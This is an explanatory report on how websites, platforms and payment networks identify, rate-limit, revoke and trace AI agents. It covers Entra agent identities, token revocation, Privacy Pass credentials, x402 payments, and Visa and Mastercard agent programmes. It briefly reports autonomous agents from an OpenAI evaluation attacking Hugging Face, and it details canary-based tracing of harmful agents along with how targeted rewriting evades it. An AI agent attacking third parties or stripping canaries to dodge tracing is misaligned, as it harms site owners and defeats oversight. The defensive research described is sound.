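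An agent's sponsor links it to someone responsible. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) says that an administrator should be able to ask "who is responsible for this agent?" and get a quick, reliable answer. However, the sponsor can be a group, and naming a group of forty people makes it less clear who is responsible than naming one person.

An administrator can disable an agent by selecting it and pressing a button. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that the agent can then no longer obtain tokens, but its entry stays in the directory for investigators. The administrator can also disable a blueprint, the template from which a company creates a family of agents, or set a policy that blocks every agent in the organisation. Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) reports that a sponsor who wants a disabled agent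 back has to ask an owner or administrator. According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra also deletes the agents created from it, and the administrator has 30 days to undo this.

Some of the usual login protections do not work for agents. An agent can't answer a prompt on a phone, so Microsoft lists multi-factor authentication among the controls that do not apply to agent identities. When an agent requests a token, Microsoft's Entra decides whether to allow the agent, based partly on how risky it looks.

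Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to build agents under generic application identities, which are harder to distinguish from other software. Cloudflare's default rules create a similar incentive on the open web. An employer can address this problem more easily because it can discipline staff who bypass the directory.

### What revocation stops

Disabling an agent stops it from getting new tokens. It may not stop the agent from using a token it already has.

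*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets the standard way for software to ask a provider to cancel a token. The provider cancels it immediately, although the final draft allows for a short delay while the change reaches all its servers. The larger delay occurs at the services that accept the token. Some check each token with the provider and learn that it is no longer valid, but others accept self-contained tokens, whose signature and contents they can check without contacting the provider.

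Entra issues the self-contained type, so a service that checks the token without contacting Entra can't tell that it has been revoked, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains. If the calendar service works this way, the traveller withdrew permission after 20 minutes but the agent can still read the calendar for another 40. Engineers drafted a standard for a list of revoked tokens that services could check, but the draft expired without being adopted.

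Microsoft says that when an administrator deactivates an ordinary application, its existing tokens also remain valid until they expire. Their lifetime is configurable and by default is roughly 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra alerts a service to events such as an account being disabled, and the service cuts off access in near real time. Only some Microsoft 365 services support it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). The application also has to request a suitable type of token. Collab365 advises administrators to test the whole procedure before an incident.

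Even instant revocation leaves the agent's program running, with any files it copied and any other credentials it holds. It also does not recall emails the agent has already sent.

### Many users behind one agent

Consumer agents are not tied to an employer's directory, and a personal agent such as Meta's Muse hides its users from stores. Rijo reports that Cloudflare proposed the Intermediation Principle for such cases in November 2026. Under this principle, a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as if the user had visited directly.

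Cloudflare's partial answer is the Hashed User ID, which lets a store block one customer of a shared agent. When a user, or an agent acting for one, logs in to the store, Cloudflare runs the username through a one-way calculation that always produces the same value for the same username. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes the identifier as optional and in early access for large customers. *Follow the thread* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced a dashboard in October that lets a site's staff use the identifier to investigate abuse.

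The value comes from the store's own login, so the store does not need the agent platform to label its users. For the same reason, the method does not work on agents that read pages without logging in. Cloudflare calculates a different value for each site, which protects users' privacy but also means that a ban at one store does not apply at others. A banned user can also open a new account, though Cloudflare tries to make that harder by flagging sign-ups with throwaway or random-looking email addresses.

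At best, a Hashed User ID gives the store a customer account that it can close, as it had when people shopped for themselves. The store still can't tell from the ID whether the customer wanted a disputed order or the agent misunderstood.

### Accounts that nobody has claimed

Five months before it published its principle, Cloudflare let agents open accounts with no person attached. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes how an agent trying to publish a website it has written runs into a sign-up process designed for humans, with a browser login, a dashboard and a multi-factor prompt. If the agent is working in the background, nobody is there to help it complete these steps.

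Under the new system, the agent adds one option to Cloudflare's standard publishing command. Cloudflare creates a temporary account, gives the agent's tool an access token and puts the program online. It also creates a link that the agent can pass to a person, who has 60 minutes to claim the account and make it permanent. If nobody does, the account expires. Cloudflare changed its tool to display a message about the option so agents would find it without human help.

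Chatterjee says the reason is commercial, since a stuck agent "may choose to deploy elsewhere". A company that requires a name first risks losing business to one that does not, which is a small example of the difficulty in Kraakman's third condition.

Probably little accountability is lost, since many free hosting accounts require little more than an email address. The 60-minute limit also restricts what each account can do. But an hour is long enough for a fake bank page to collect passwords, and the limit does little to prevent abuse unless Cloudflare can stop one party from opening many accounts.

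### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

Some agents will carry no useful credential. In 2026, autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, whose evaluation had produced them. The connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations converged.

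Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, recount this case and propose a faster way to make such connections. The victim of a harmful agent can see what it does but not who runs it. The vendor of the model behind the agent has logs that connect every request to an account, but it does not know which of its many sessions is the harmful one. The proposal is to plant a marker that both sides can see:

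1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. The paper calls this signal a canary.
2. The agent passes what it has read to its model, so the canary enters the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised body asks each participating vendor to search its logs for the canary within a narrow period around the time the agent read it.
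4. The vendor finds the matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend an account holder, or disclose the details through a legal process.

The simplest canary is a made-up case number in a reply to a suspected scam agent. It works if the operator is not trying to hide, but an operator who wants to hide can remove the number by rewriting every incoming message before the model sees it.

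For that situation the researchers use properties of meaning and style, which survive rewriting better. In a phone call, these might be the caller's mood and how they frame the conversation. Many callers are angry, so a single property can't identify anyone. The authorised body therefore draws a secret combination, for example five properties from a list of 30, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least three of them. The researchers chose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them also damages the agent's work.

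They tested this in three settings. The first used conversations generated by a small language model, with about 180,000 unmarked ones for comparison. The second used real web pages, and the third used a hacking agent that tried to solve 15 purpose-built security challenges. The table shows how many marked sessions the search found using five properties, and how many unmarked sessions it matched by mistake.

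| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties and alters every one it finds. This defeated the search in most conversations. A search with nine properties still found 84.7% of the conversations, while the rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. An operator could also discard any message that contains suspiciously many of the listed properties. At the strict settings the researchers chose for this test, this would discard 84% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

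Even a low rate of false matches is a serious problem when a vendor searches many conversations. If a vendor had 100,000 conversations in the search period, a rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 innocent matches for one guilty one. A stricter search reduced the rate to 0.2%, or 200 innocent matches, but missed about a fifth of the marked conversations. At either rate, a vendor that automatically suspended the account behind every match would mostly punish the wrong people. Chocron and colleagues treat the output as a list of candidates for investigators to review. If the agent is still active, investigators could shorten the list by repeating the exercise with a new combination.

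The tests did not use a commercial vendor's logs. In two of the settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The method also needs a place to plant the canary, a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, and an operator who uses a hosted model. It cannot trace agents that run on the operator's own hardware. A successful trace identifies an account, and how much that reveals depends on the vendor's checks when it opened the account.

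### What caller authentication did to robocalls

The United States telephone network offers a longer record. Scammers could once display almost any number on the recipient's phone. Congress passed a law against this in 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large carriers to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021.

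In this system, the carrier where a call starts attaches a cryptographic signature and one of three ratings. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to use the number. A C means only that the carrier knows where the call entered its network. The carrier at the other end checks the signature and can use the rating when deciding whether to label or block the call.

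The FCC backed the signatures with the threat of cutting providers off from the American network. Voice providers must file their plans against illegal robocalls in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, and since September 2021 other carriers have had to refuse calls that come directly from a provider not listed there. The FCC removed few providers from the database at first, starting with Global UC in November 2022. In December 2024 it warned about 2,400 providers that their filings were deficient, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200.

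The number of robocalls hardly changed. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion in 2021, 50.3 billion in 2022, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell from more than 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024. YouMail's estimate includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so fraudulent calls may have fallen while lawful ones rose, or people may have stopped bothering to complain. Neither series isolates the effect of signatures.

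Call signatures had gaps from the start. Older telephone equipment cannot carry them, so calls that pass through it arrive unsigned. A scammer can also rent a real number instead of faking one. Carriers, meanwhile, earn money from the calls they vouch for. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls displayed the number of a former state party chair who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A rating without checking whether the caller had a right to use that number, and later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

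Cutting off a known source worked better. In July 2022 the FCC ordered carriers to stop carrying calls from a large operation that sold fake car warranties. By December, car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%, according to figures the FCC cited from the call-blocking company RoboKiller. But YouMail's total for the year was almost the same as in 2021, so other kinds of call did not fall by much.

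Investigators find such sources by tracing a call backwards. An industry group asks the last carrier which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the origin. FCC rules give carriers 24 hours to answer. The method that Chocron and colleagues propose would depend on a request to AI vendors, but no comparable rule obliges vendors to answer it.

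### What sender authentication did to email

Email had the same weakness, because anyone could write any address in the "From" line. Engineers added three checks over about a decade:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key that the domain publishes.
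- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

These checks make it harder to send mail in a bank's name, but they do not stop a fraudster from buying a domain that resembles the bank's and setting up all three correctly. In 2004, when SPF was new, the security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was already passing the check.

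For years many honest senders did not authenticate their mail, because it arrived anyway. From February 2024, Google required anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Yahoo imposed similar rules on its bulk senders. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024. This is Google's own figure, and because it counts mail that senders authenticated or stopped sending, it does not show how much fraud fell.

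The same rules also covered conduct, requiring bulk senders to let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click and to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. A sender with perfect authentication still fails if too many recipients report its messages as spam. Authentication helps because it gives Google a stable name to count complaints against, so a sender can't easily shift the blame to someone else or run up complaints in a rival's name.

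### Why a few large receivers could set the terms

Google and Yahoo did this without a new law. A shop whose newsletter Gmail blocks loses a large share of its readers and can't reach them another way, so it complies. Google also benefits from acting because spam drives away its users. In telephony, thousands of providers pass calls to one another for money, and a carrier that turned down questionable business on its own would have lost revenue to its competitors. Congress and the FCC had to make them all refuse the same companies.

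A large receiver's mistake can also affect everyone at once. In April 2014 Yahoo asked other mail services to reject any message from a yahoo.com address that failed DMARC. Yahoo was trying to stop a wave of forged mail, but the change broke mailing lists all over the internet, because lists resend their members' messages from their own servers.

Like email senders, agents depend on large receivers. Cloudflare filters traffic for a large share of the web, and a handful of stores, airlines and identity providers control much of what a consumer agent would need to reach. These companies could require a delegation token that can be traced to an account, count complaints against each platform and account, and refuse agents from those with bad records. An exemption for low volumes, like Gmail's threshold of 5,000 messages, would spare hobbyists most of the paperwork. Limiting complaints would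 do more good than requiring the token alone, as it did in email.

Gmail can check every message it receives because they all arrive as email. But an online store that refuses agents without a credential would have to detect those that return posing as people, or require a credential from human visitors too.

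## Can agents be rate-limited without identifying everyone?

A store that worries about volume may not need to know who its visitors are, because it can let everyone in and limit how much each one does. Many sites do this with a token bucket, which is a running count of tokens for each visitor. Each request uses one token, and the site adds tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full. These tokens are only numbers in the site's memory, unrelated to OAuth access tokens.

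Suppose an airline allows 100 requests a minute, with a bucket that holds 20 tokens. A flight-booking agent that has been idle can load 20 pages at once. After that it gets a new token every 0.6 seconds, and the airline refuses or delays any requests beyond that rate. The agent can work in short bursts, but its long-run average can't exceed 100 requests a minute.

It is hard to decide who or what each rate limit should apply to. Suppose an airline sets a limit of 100 requests a minute, and 1,200 agents arrive with separate identities. If the limit applies to each identity, together they can send 120,000 requests a minute. If the airline counts them all as one operator, they can send only 100, or one request per agent every 12 minutes. Separate limits would barely slow a ticket scalper who runs all 1,200 agents, but a single limit would make a shopping assistant useless to 1,200 travellers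 who share it.

Sites have mostly set rate limits by IP address, using guesswork to adjust the limits for shared addresses. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that allows each client 10 requests a second but raises the limit to 100 for an address that seems to belong to a VPN. Agents make this guesswork harder. Those on the same platform share a small range of addresses and run the same software, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out.

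Mozilla (2026) argues that a limit has to count something scarce, such as phone numbers, paid subscriptions or accounts in good standing. The scalper needs 1,200 of whatever the airline counts, which would cost $12 for email addresses at one cent each and $6,000 for subscriptions at $5 each. This works without the subscribers' names, but the airline needs a way to count subscriptions without learning whose they are.

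### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which a system can have only two of three properties. Roughly, a system is decentralised if anyone can take part without a gatekeeper's permission. It is anonymous if sites can't tell who a visitor is or link their visits. It is accountable if visitors who misbehave can't escape the consequences by coming back under a new identity.

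The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so if an airline blocks a scalper, the scalper can return with a clean record. The airline then has to spend more on detection and spare capacity.

Logins make a system decentralised and accountable, because any site can require an account and close it after abuse. But they reduce privacy, because the site knows who its visitors are, and a service such as "Log in with Google" also lets Google see which sites they visit.

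To combine anonymity with accountability, someone must set and enforce rules about who may vouch for visitors. Cloudflare says no widely deployed system provides both anonymity and accountability for the same party. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, come close. An Apple device receives a limited batch of one-time tokens and can show them to websites without linking its visits. Mozilla says the tokens show that rate limits work, but objects that users must have hardware that the manufacturer ultimately controls.

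In the same post that describes the trilemma, Cloudflare calls decentralisation "mandatory on the open Web" and still sets out to build a system with all three properties.

### How Privacy Pass works

Apple's tokens use Privacy Pass, an IETF standard that divides the work among four roles. In Cloudflare's proposal for agents, they would work like this:

- The attester is the AI platform. It checks that the user has logged in and has not exceeded an allowance, such as 100 tokens an hour.
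- The issuer trusts the attester's check and signs the tokens.
- The client is the user's agent, which holds the tokens and spends one on each request.
- The origin is the airline's website. It decides which issuers to trust and accepts each token only once.

A technique called a blind signature keeps the tokens anonymous. The client picks a long random number *m*, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without seeing *m*. In the version based on the RSA cryptosystem, the issuer has a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*, and raising a number to one and then the other gives back the original number. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The client picks a second random number *r* and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*ᵈ × *r*. The client divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.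 The standard also scrambles and pads *m* first. When the agent later shows *m* and its signature to the airline, even the issuer can't tell which user the token came from.

Cloudflare's network handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for privacy relay services, which hide users' network addresses. For agents, the main weakness is that the issuer can't withdraw one agent's tokens after issuing them. If an agent with 100 tokens tries a stolen card on its second request, the airline can refuse that request but can't recognise the other 98 tokens. The issuer could change its signing key, but that would cancel everyone's tokens.

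The airline also cannot tell an issuer that its tokens tend to come from abusers, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust. The platform counts its own users, so it could cheat by handing out too many tokens. Cloudflare argues that this would risk the platform's reputation, because issuers could stop trusting it. But the anonymity that protects honest users also makes such cheating harder to detect.

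### Credentials that a site can take back

Engineers have proposed two successors. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the batch of tokens with one credential that a client can show up to a fixed number of times, with no visible link between uses. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of an efficient older type. Checking each use took longer, though, and a site still can't revoke the credential.

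The IETF's Privacy Pass working group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026, according to the record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group had failed to find an attractive version whose anonymity would survive quantum computers. Without that protection, someone could record visits now and link them years later.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) let a site penalise bad behaviour directly. Each credential holds a balance of credits that the site can reduce but can't see. Suppose the airline starts each agent with 100 credits and deducts one for a search and 30 for a failed card payment. For each request, the agent gives up its current credential and proves that its balance is high enough. The airline then issues a new credential with the reduced balance. After ten searches and three failed payments, the agent has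 no credits left. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* explains that a site can also cut an agent off immediately by keeping the old credential and issuing no replacement.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the site that the balance is high enough without revealing anything else. Schlesinger and Katz (2026) say in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that even unlimited computing power would not let an issuer link a client's transactions, so ACT should avoid the problem that ended work on ARC. ACT is slower to use because an agent has to wait for its new credential before making another request. The February 2026 specification was still an individual draft.

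ACT is now part of a larger plan called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced in June 2026. PACT would let one site vouch for a visitor to another. In Mozilla's account, a site that already knows the user, perhaps because the user pays for a subscription, acts as an "anchor" and issues an anonymous endorsement. The airline, or a company working for it, acts as "moderator" and exchanges the endorsement for a credential whose limit it can raise or lower. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

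An agent could carry its user's credential. If the agent misbehaved, the user would lose access too, as Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) explain in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a July draft of the design. Agents could also have their own anchors. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* objects that PACT only shows that a person is present and doesn't deal with agents acting alone. The July draft, however, says the same architecture can serve autonomous crawlers. But a credential would not show what anyone had authorised an agent to do. When the companies announced the plan, they had released nothing that a site could use.

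### Does the trilemma hold?

The answer depends partly on whether "accountable" means that a site can slow a visitor down, shut the visitor out, or find out who the visitor is. Credit tokens allow the first two while keeping the visitor anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same tools to bots and concludes that a site could limit each bot's requests but could not keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot did. Identifying the person conflicts with anonymity unless a trusted third party holds the name, as Chan and colleagues suggested.

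Decentralisation is harder to reconcile with the other two. Because the airline can't see which anchor vouched for a newcomer, it has to give every newcomer the same starting limit, which Mozilla acknowledges is in practice the limit suited to the weakest anchor. If the airline adds an anchor whose accounts cost almost nothing, it must either lower the starting limit for everyone or let the scalper in cheaply. Good behaviour can raise a visitor's limit later, but that doesn't help a traveller who visits once.

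The design also counts endorsements rather than people. A scalper with accounts at ten anchors could apparently obtain ten credentials from the same airline, which couldn't connect them. The airline could protect itself by trusting only a few strict anchors, but that would make the system more centralised. To address this, Mozilla proposes that visitors' browsers submit encrypted reports that reveal only totals, so a site could see how much abuse came through each anchor without identifying anyone, but it has yet to work out many of the details.

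The trilemma is therefore a trade-off. A system can be anonymous, fairly open and able to ban abusers, but the more freely it lets companies vouch for visitors, the less a site can rely on each endorsement.

### From proving to requiring

Cloudflare raises a serious objection to its own project: "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A token that now shows its holder solved a puzzle could later show that the holder has an approved device, or an account with Apple or Google. Sites could then turn away people with old phones or unusual software. Google proposed something similar in 2023 with Web Environment Integrity, which would have let sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device, but abandoned it the same year.

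Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access by demanding logins, blocking VPNs and studying the quirks of visitors' browsers, often without telling them. It argues that an explicit request for proof is at least visible, and a browser can refuse it on the user's behalf. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. Cloudflare says "we should stop" if approval from certain manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

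The comparison with current practice is fair, but the promise to stop is weak because nobody would be responsible for enforcing it. Each site would choose which anchors to accept, and a site that loses money to bots has little reason to care whether the whole web stays open.

Mozilla offers a more practical safeguard. A visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, so nobody would be worse off than today. But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. A scalper's agents could therefore solve them too, and the airline would soon have a reason to remove that option. Anyone who didn't want to open an account would then need an endorsement.

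### Charging for each request

Charging for each request can limit agents without counting identities. At a tenth of a cent per request, a scraper sending 120,000 requests a minute would owe $7,200 after an hour, whether it used one identity or 1,200. A traveller's agent that opened 50 pages would owe five cents.

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, has long had a response code for this, 402 or "Payment Required", but for decades it had no standard use. The x402 protocol gives it one. When an agent requests a page, the site returns a 402 response with a price. The agent resends the request with a payment attached, usually in stablecoins, and receives the page. The buyer doesn't need an account because "the payment itself is the credential", as Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* puts it.

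In 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which lets a site charge AI crawlers for each page they fetch. Its Monetization Gateway extends the idea to other automated visitors, and to data and software tools as well as pages. Cloudflare opened a waiting list for the gateway in July 2026 and later a closed beta for sellers in the United States. Amazon's equivalent was already generally available in July, according to InfoQ (2026).

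On 4 August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that AI agents would use to make payments, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*. A person would put money in a main wallet and give each agent a smaller one. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, lists controls including an allowance, a maximum payment size and a list of approved sellers. An agent could show sellers a permanent name or stay pseudonymous. At launch, customers could only reserve the name.

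The wallet's limits protect the owner from the agent, since a confused agent with $10 can lose only $10. But the owner sets those limits, so they don't protect a website from an owner who wants the agent to cause trouble.

Prices work best against people who want many pages but gain little from each, such as an operator copying a whole site in case some of it proves useful. They also discourage agents from repeatedly fetching unchanged pages, which Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe in *Building an open Agentic Internet* as a common waste even among well-behaved bots.

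Per-request charges don't deter people who earn much more from each request than they pay for it. If a scalper's agents need 2,000 requests to get one concert ticket, a charge of $0.001 per request adds $2 to the price of a ticket that might resell at a profit of $100. The calculation is similar for criminals testing stolen cards or guessing passwords, who may also be paying with someone else's money. Large AI companies can afford almost any price that a small publisher would dare to set, but a graduate student or a volunteer archive may not be able to, even if the site's owner would have welcomed them.

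Galilee and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A nonprofit that publishes data could block anyone who exceeds its rate limit but let them pay to continue, and use the money to cover the extra load. This makes sense when the harm is the cost of running servers, but not for password guessing, which the site's operator wants to stop even if the guesser is willing to pay. And if only agents have to pay, they have one more reason to pose as people.

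### A legal duty to limit automated traders

All of these limits are voluntary, but United States securities law includes a compulsory one. Stock exchanges accept orders only through member firms, mostly brokers. By the late 2000s, some brokers were letting customers' trading programs send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the brokers' own names. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned this "naked access" with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule.

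The rule requires a broker to run automated checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, because they duplicate earlier orders, or because of their size, individually or over a short period. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

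The best-known failure under the rule happened at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US stocks, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, instructions meant for the new software activated an old, unused function on that server. The function kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them.

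While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight lost more than $460 million. In October 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

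Everyone knew who was sending the orders, but that didn't prevent the losses. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. If it had, the limit could have stopped the losses early. Nobody publishes a count of the runaway programs that brokers' checks have stopped, so this one failure doesn't show that the rule is ineffective.

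Such a rule is easier to apply to stocks than to AI agents. Every order has to pass through a firm that the SEC can inspect and fine, while anyone with a computer can send a request to a website. A broker has to settle the trades it sends, so it can lose its own money if a customer's program goes wrong. An AI platform usually loses nothing when an agent overloads someone else's site. The SEC can also measure the danger in dollars and shares, but web requests have no common measure, since one may fetch a weather forecast and the next may try a stolen password. Exchanges can also cancel some obviously mistaken trades, as they did for six stocks in Knight's case.

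The nearest equivalent to a broker is the platform that runs an agent, because it can see how many requests the agent sends across all websites. An agent that sends 90 requests a minute to each of 1,000 websites stays under a limit of 100 at each site while sending 90,000 a minute overall. The platform could cap each customer's total, and a law could require it to. But the cap would not apply to operators who run open-weight models themselves.

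## Can payment networks control agents, and how well have payment cut-offs worked?

An operator who runs an open-weight model at home escapes the limits an AI platform sets, but may still have to pay for things. The companies that handle card payments already check every transaction and can refuse it.

As in the flight example, a charge goes from the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the cardholder's bank, called the issuer. The issuer checks the account, judges the risk of fraud and approves or declines the charge within seconds, though the money moves later. The network sets the rules for both banks.

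Card rules have no obvious place for an agent acting between the cardholder and the merchant. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that networks sort payments into those a cardholder starts and those a merchant starts later with the cardholder's earlier permission, such as a subscription. If the traveller tells an agent to buy when the fare drops below CHF 300, and the agent buys nine days later, the traveller is not present and the airline has no earlier permission to rely on.

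Fraud checks can also block purchases by agents. Under 3-D Secure, the usual check for online card payments, the issuer can examine up to 150 details about the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent on a rented server has an unusual internet address and does not type like a person, so the issuer asks for a code or a fingerprint that the agent can't supply. The networks had a commercial reason to build something for agents because their own security was blocking sales.

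### Mastercard's agentic tokens

Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, gives each agent its own payment credential. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025) describes most of the procedure, which would work like this for the flight:

1. The company behind the agent registers it with Mastercard, which verifies the agent and gives it a unique identity.
2. The traveller adds a card, and Mastercard issues an agentic token, which stands in for the card number and is tied to that agent.
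3. The traveller sets limits, such as a maximum price and an expiry date.
4. The agent signs its requests to the airline's website with Web Bot Auth. The airline's CDN checks the signature, so the airline does not have to write any new code.
5. At checkout, the agent enters a version of the token that fits the ordinary card fields.
6. The issuer can see that a registered agent is buying, and approves or declines the charge.

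The traveller has the most control at the third step. Fourez and Haymond (2025), in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, say that an agent acts only within the permissions and limits its user sets. Mastercard's May 2026 report, *Encoding trust*, says a token can specify which agent may spend, how much, how often, at which merchants and for what purpose. In its example, a restaurant group's agent may spend up to $3,000 a week on fresh ingredients. When a supplier offers a bundle of vegetables, knives and spirits, the token approves the vegetables and blocks the rest.

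Restricting which items an agent can buy would be harder than capping its spending. An ordinary card authorisation gives the issuer the merchant and the total, but usually not the items in the basket. Mastercard's framework can include the cart's contents, but only merchants that go beyond the no-code version exchange that information. For most purchases, an issuer can therefore reliably limit only the amount, the date and the merchant or type of merchant.

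A token cannot enforce a condition that nobody thought to state. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's protocol deals mainly with what the merchant can verify. When Visa launched the protocol in October 2025, it said an agent could tell a merchant that the agent is trusted and intends to look at or buy a product, and whether the merchant already knows the consumer. The agent can also include payment details.

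The agent's developer first registers with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. When the agent visits a store, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare runs the usual Web Bot Auth checks and reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. It also rejects the request if it has recently seen the same nonce, a value that the agent may use only once. Mastercard's version uses the same checks with Mastercard's own directory.

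Under basic Web Bot Auth, someone who captures a signature may be able to reuse it on other pages of the same site until it expires. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) fixes this by tying each signature to one site, one page and one use. It also gives the merchant more reason to trust the name behind the signature, because Visa has approved the agent.

Visa checks who built the agent more firmly than what the user wanted. Goodwin says Visa requires the agent's provider to authenticate the user's instruction, keep the agent within it and preserve the records. So the company whose agent might go wrong also enforces most of the limits on it. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

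Visa added two products in June 2026, Agent Score and the Agentic Directory. Despite its name, Agent Score rates merchants' websites on whether agents can navigate them and complete tasks (Visa, 2026). The Agentic Directory is closer to an enforcement tool, because it lists the agents and merchants that Visa has verified as legitimate. A merchant could decide to serve only the agents on the list, which would give Visa a say in which agents can shop there.

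### Who can cancel, and who pays for a mistake

Several parties can stop a registered agent from spending. The user can withdraw its permission. The issuer can decline a charge or freeze the card, and Goodwin notes that banks may refuse to let customers use their cards with agents at all. The network can expel the agent's provider, which affects every user of that provider. Cancelling a single token is the least disruptive option because the user's card keeps working everywhere else. None of these measures reverses a purchase that has already gone through.

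The rules on who pays are less settled. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a debit card or bank account, US law presumes that the agent's transfers were authorised, even when the consumer did not intend them. Credit cards offer a little more protection, since the cardholder can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss from these disputes.

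Visa has since written its own answer. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date its first framework for agent payments to 18 April. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute services to merchants, describes the October edition. It makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. It also lets Visa disqualify a provider. But it creates no special procedure for disputes, so a complaint about an agent's purchase goes through the process that networks designed for human buyers:

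- If a thief used the card, the issuer usually bears the loss, provided that the payment went through a network's agent programme with a verified agent and a token. Otherwise the merchant usually does.
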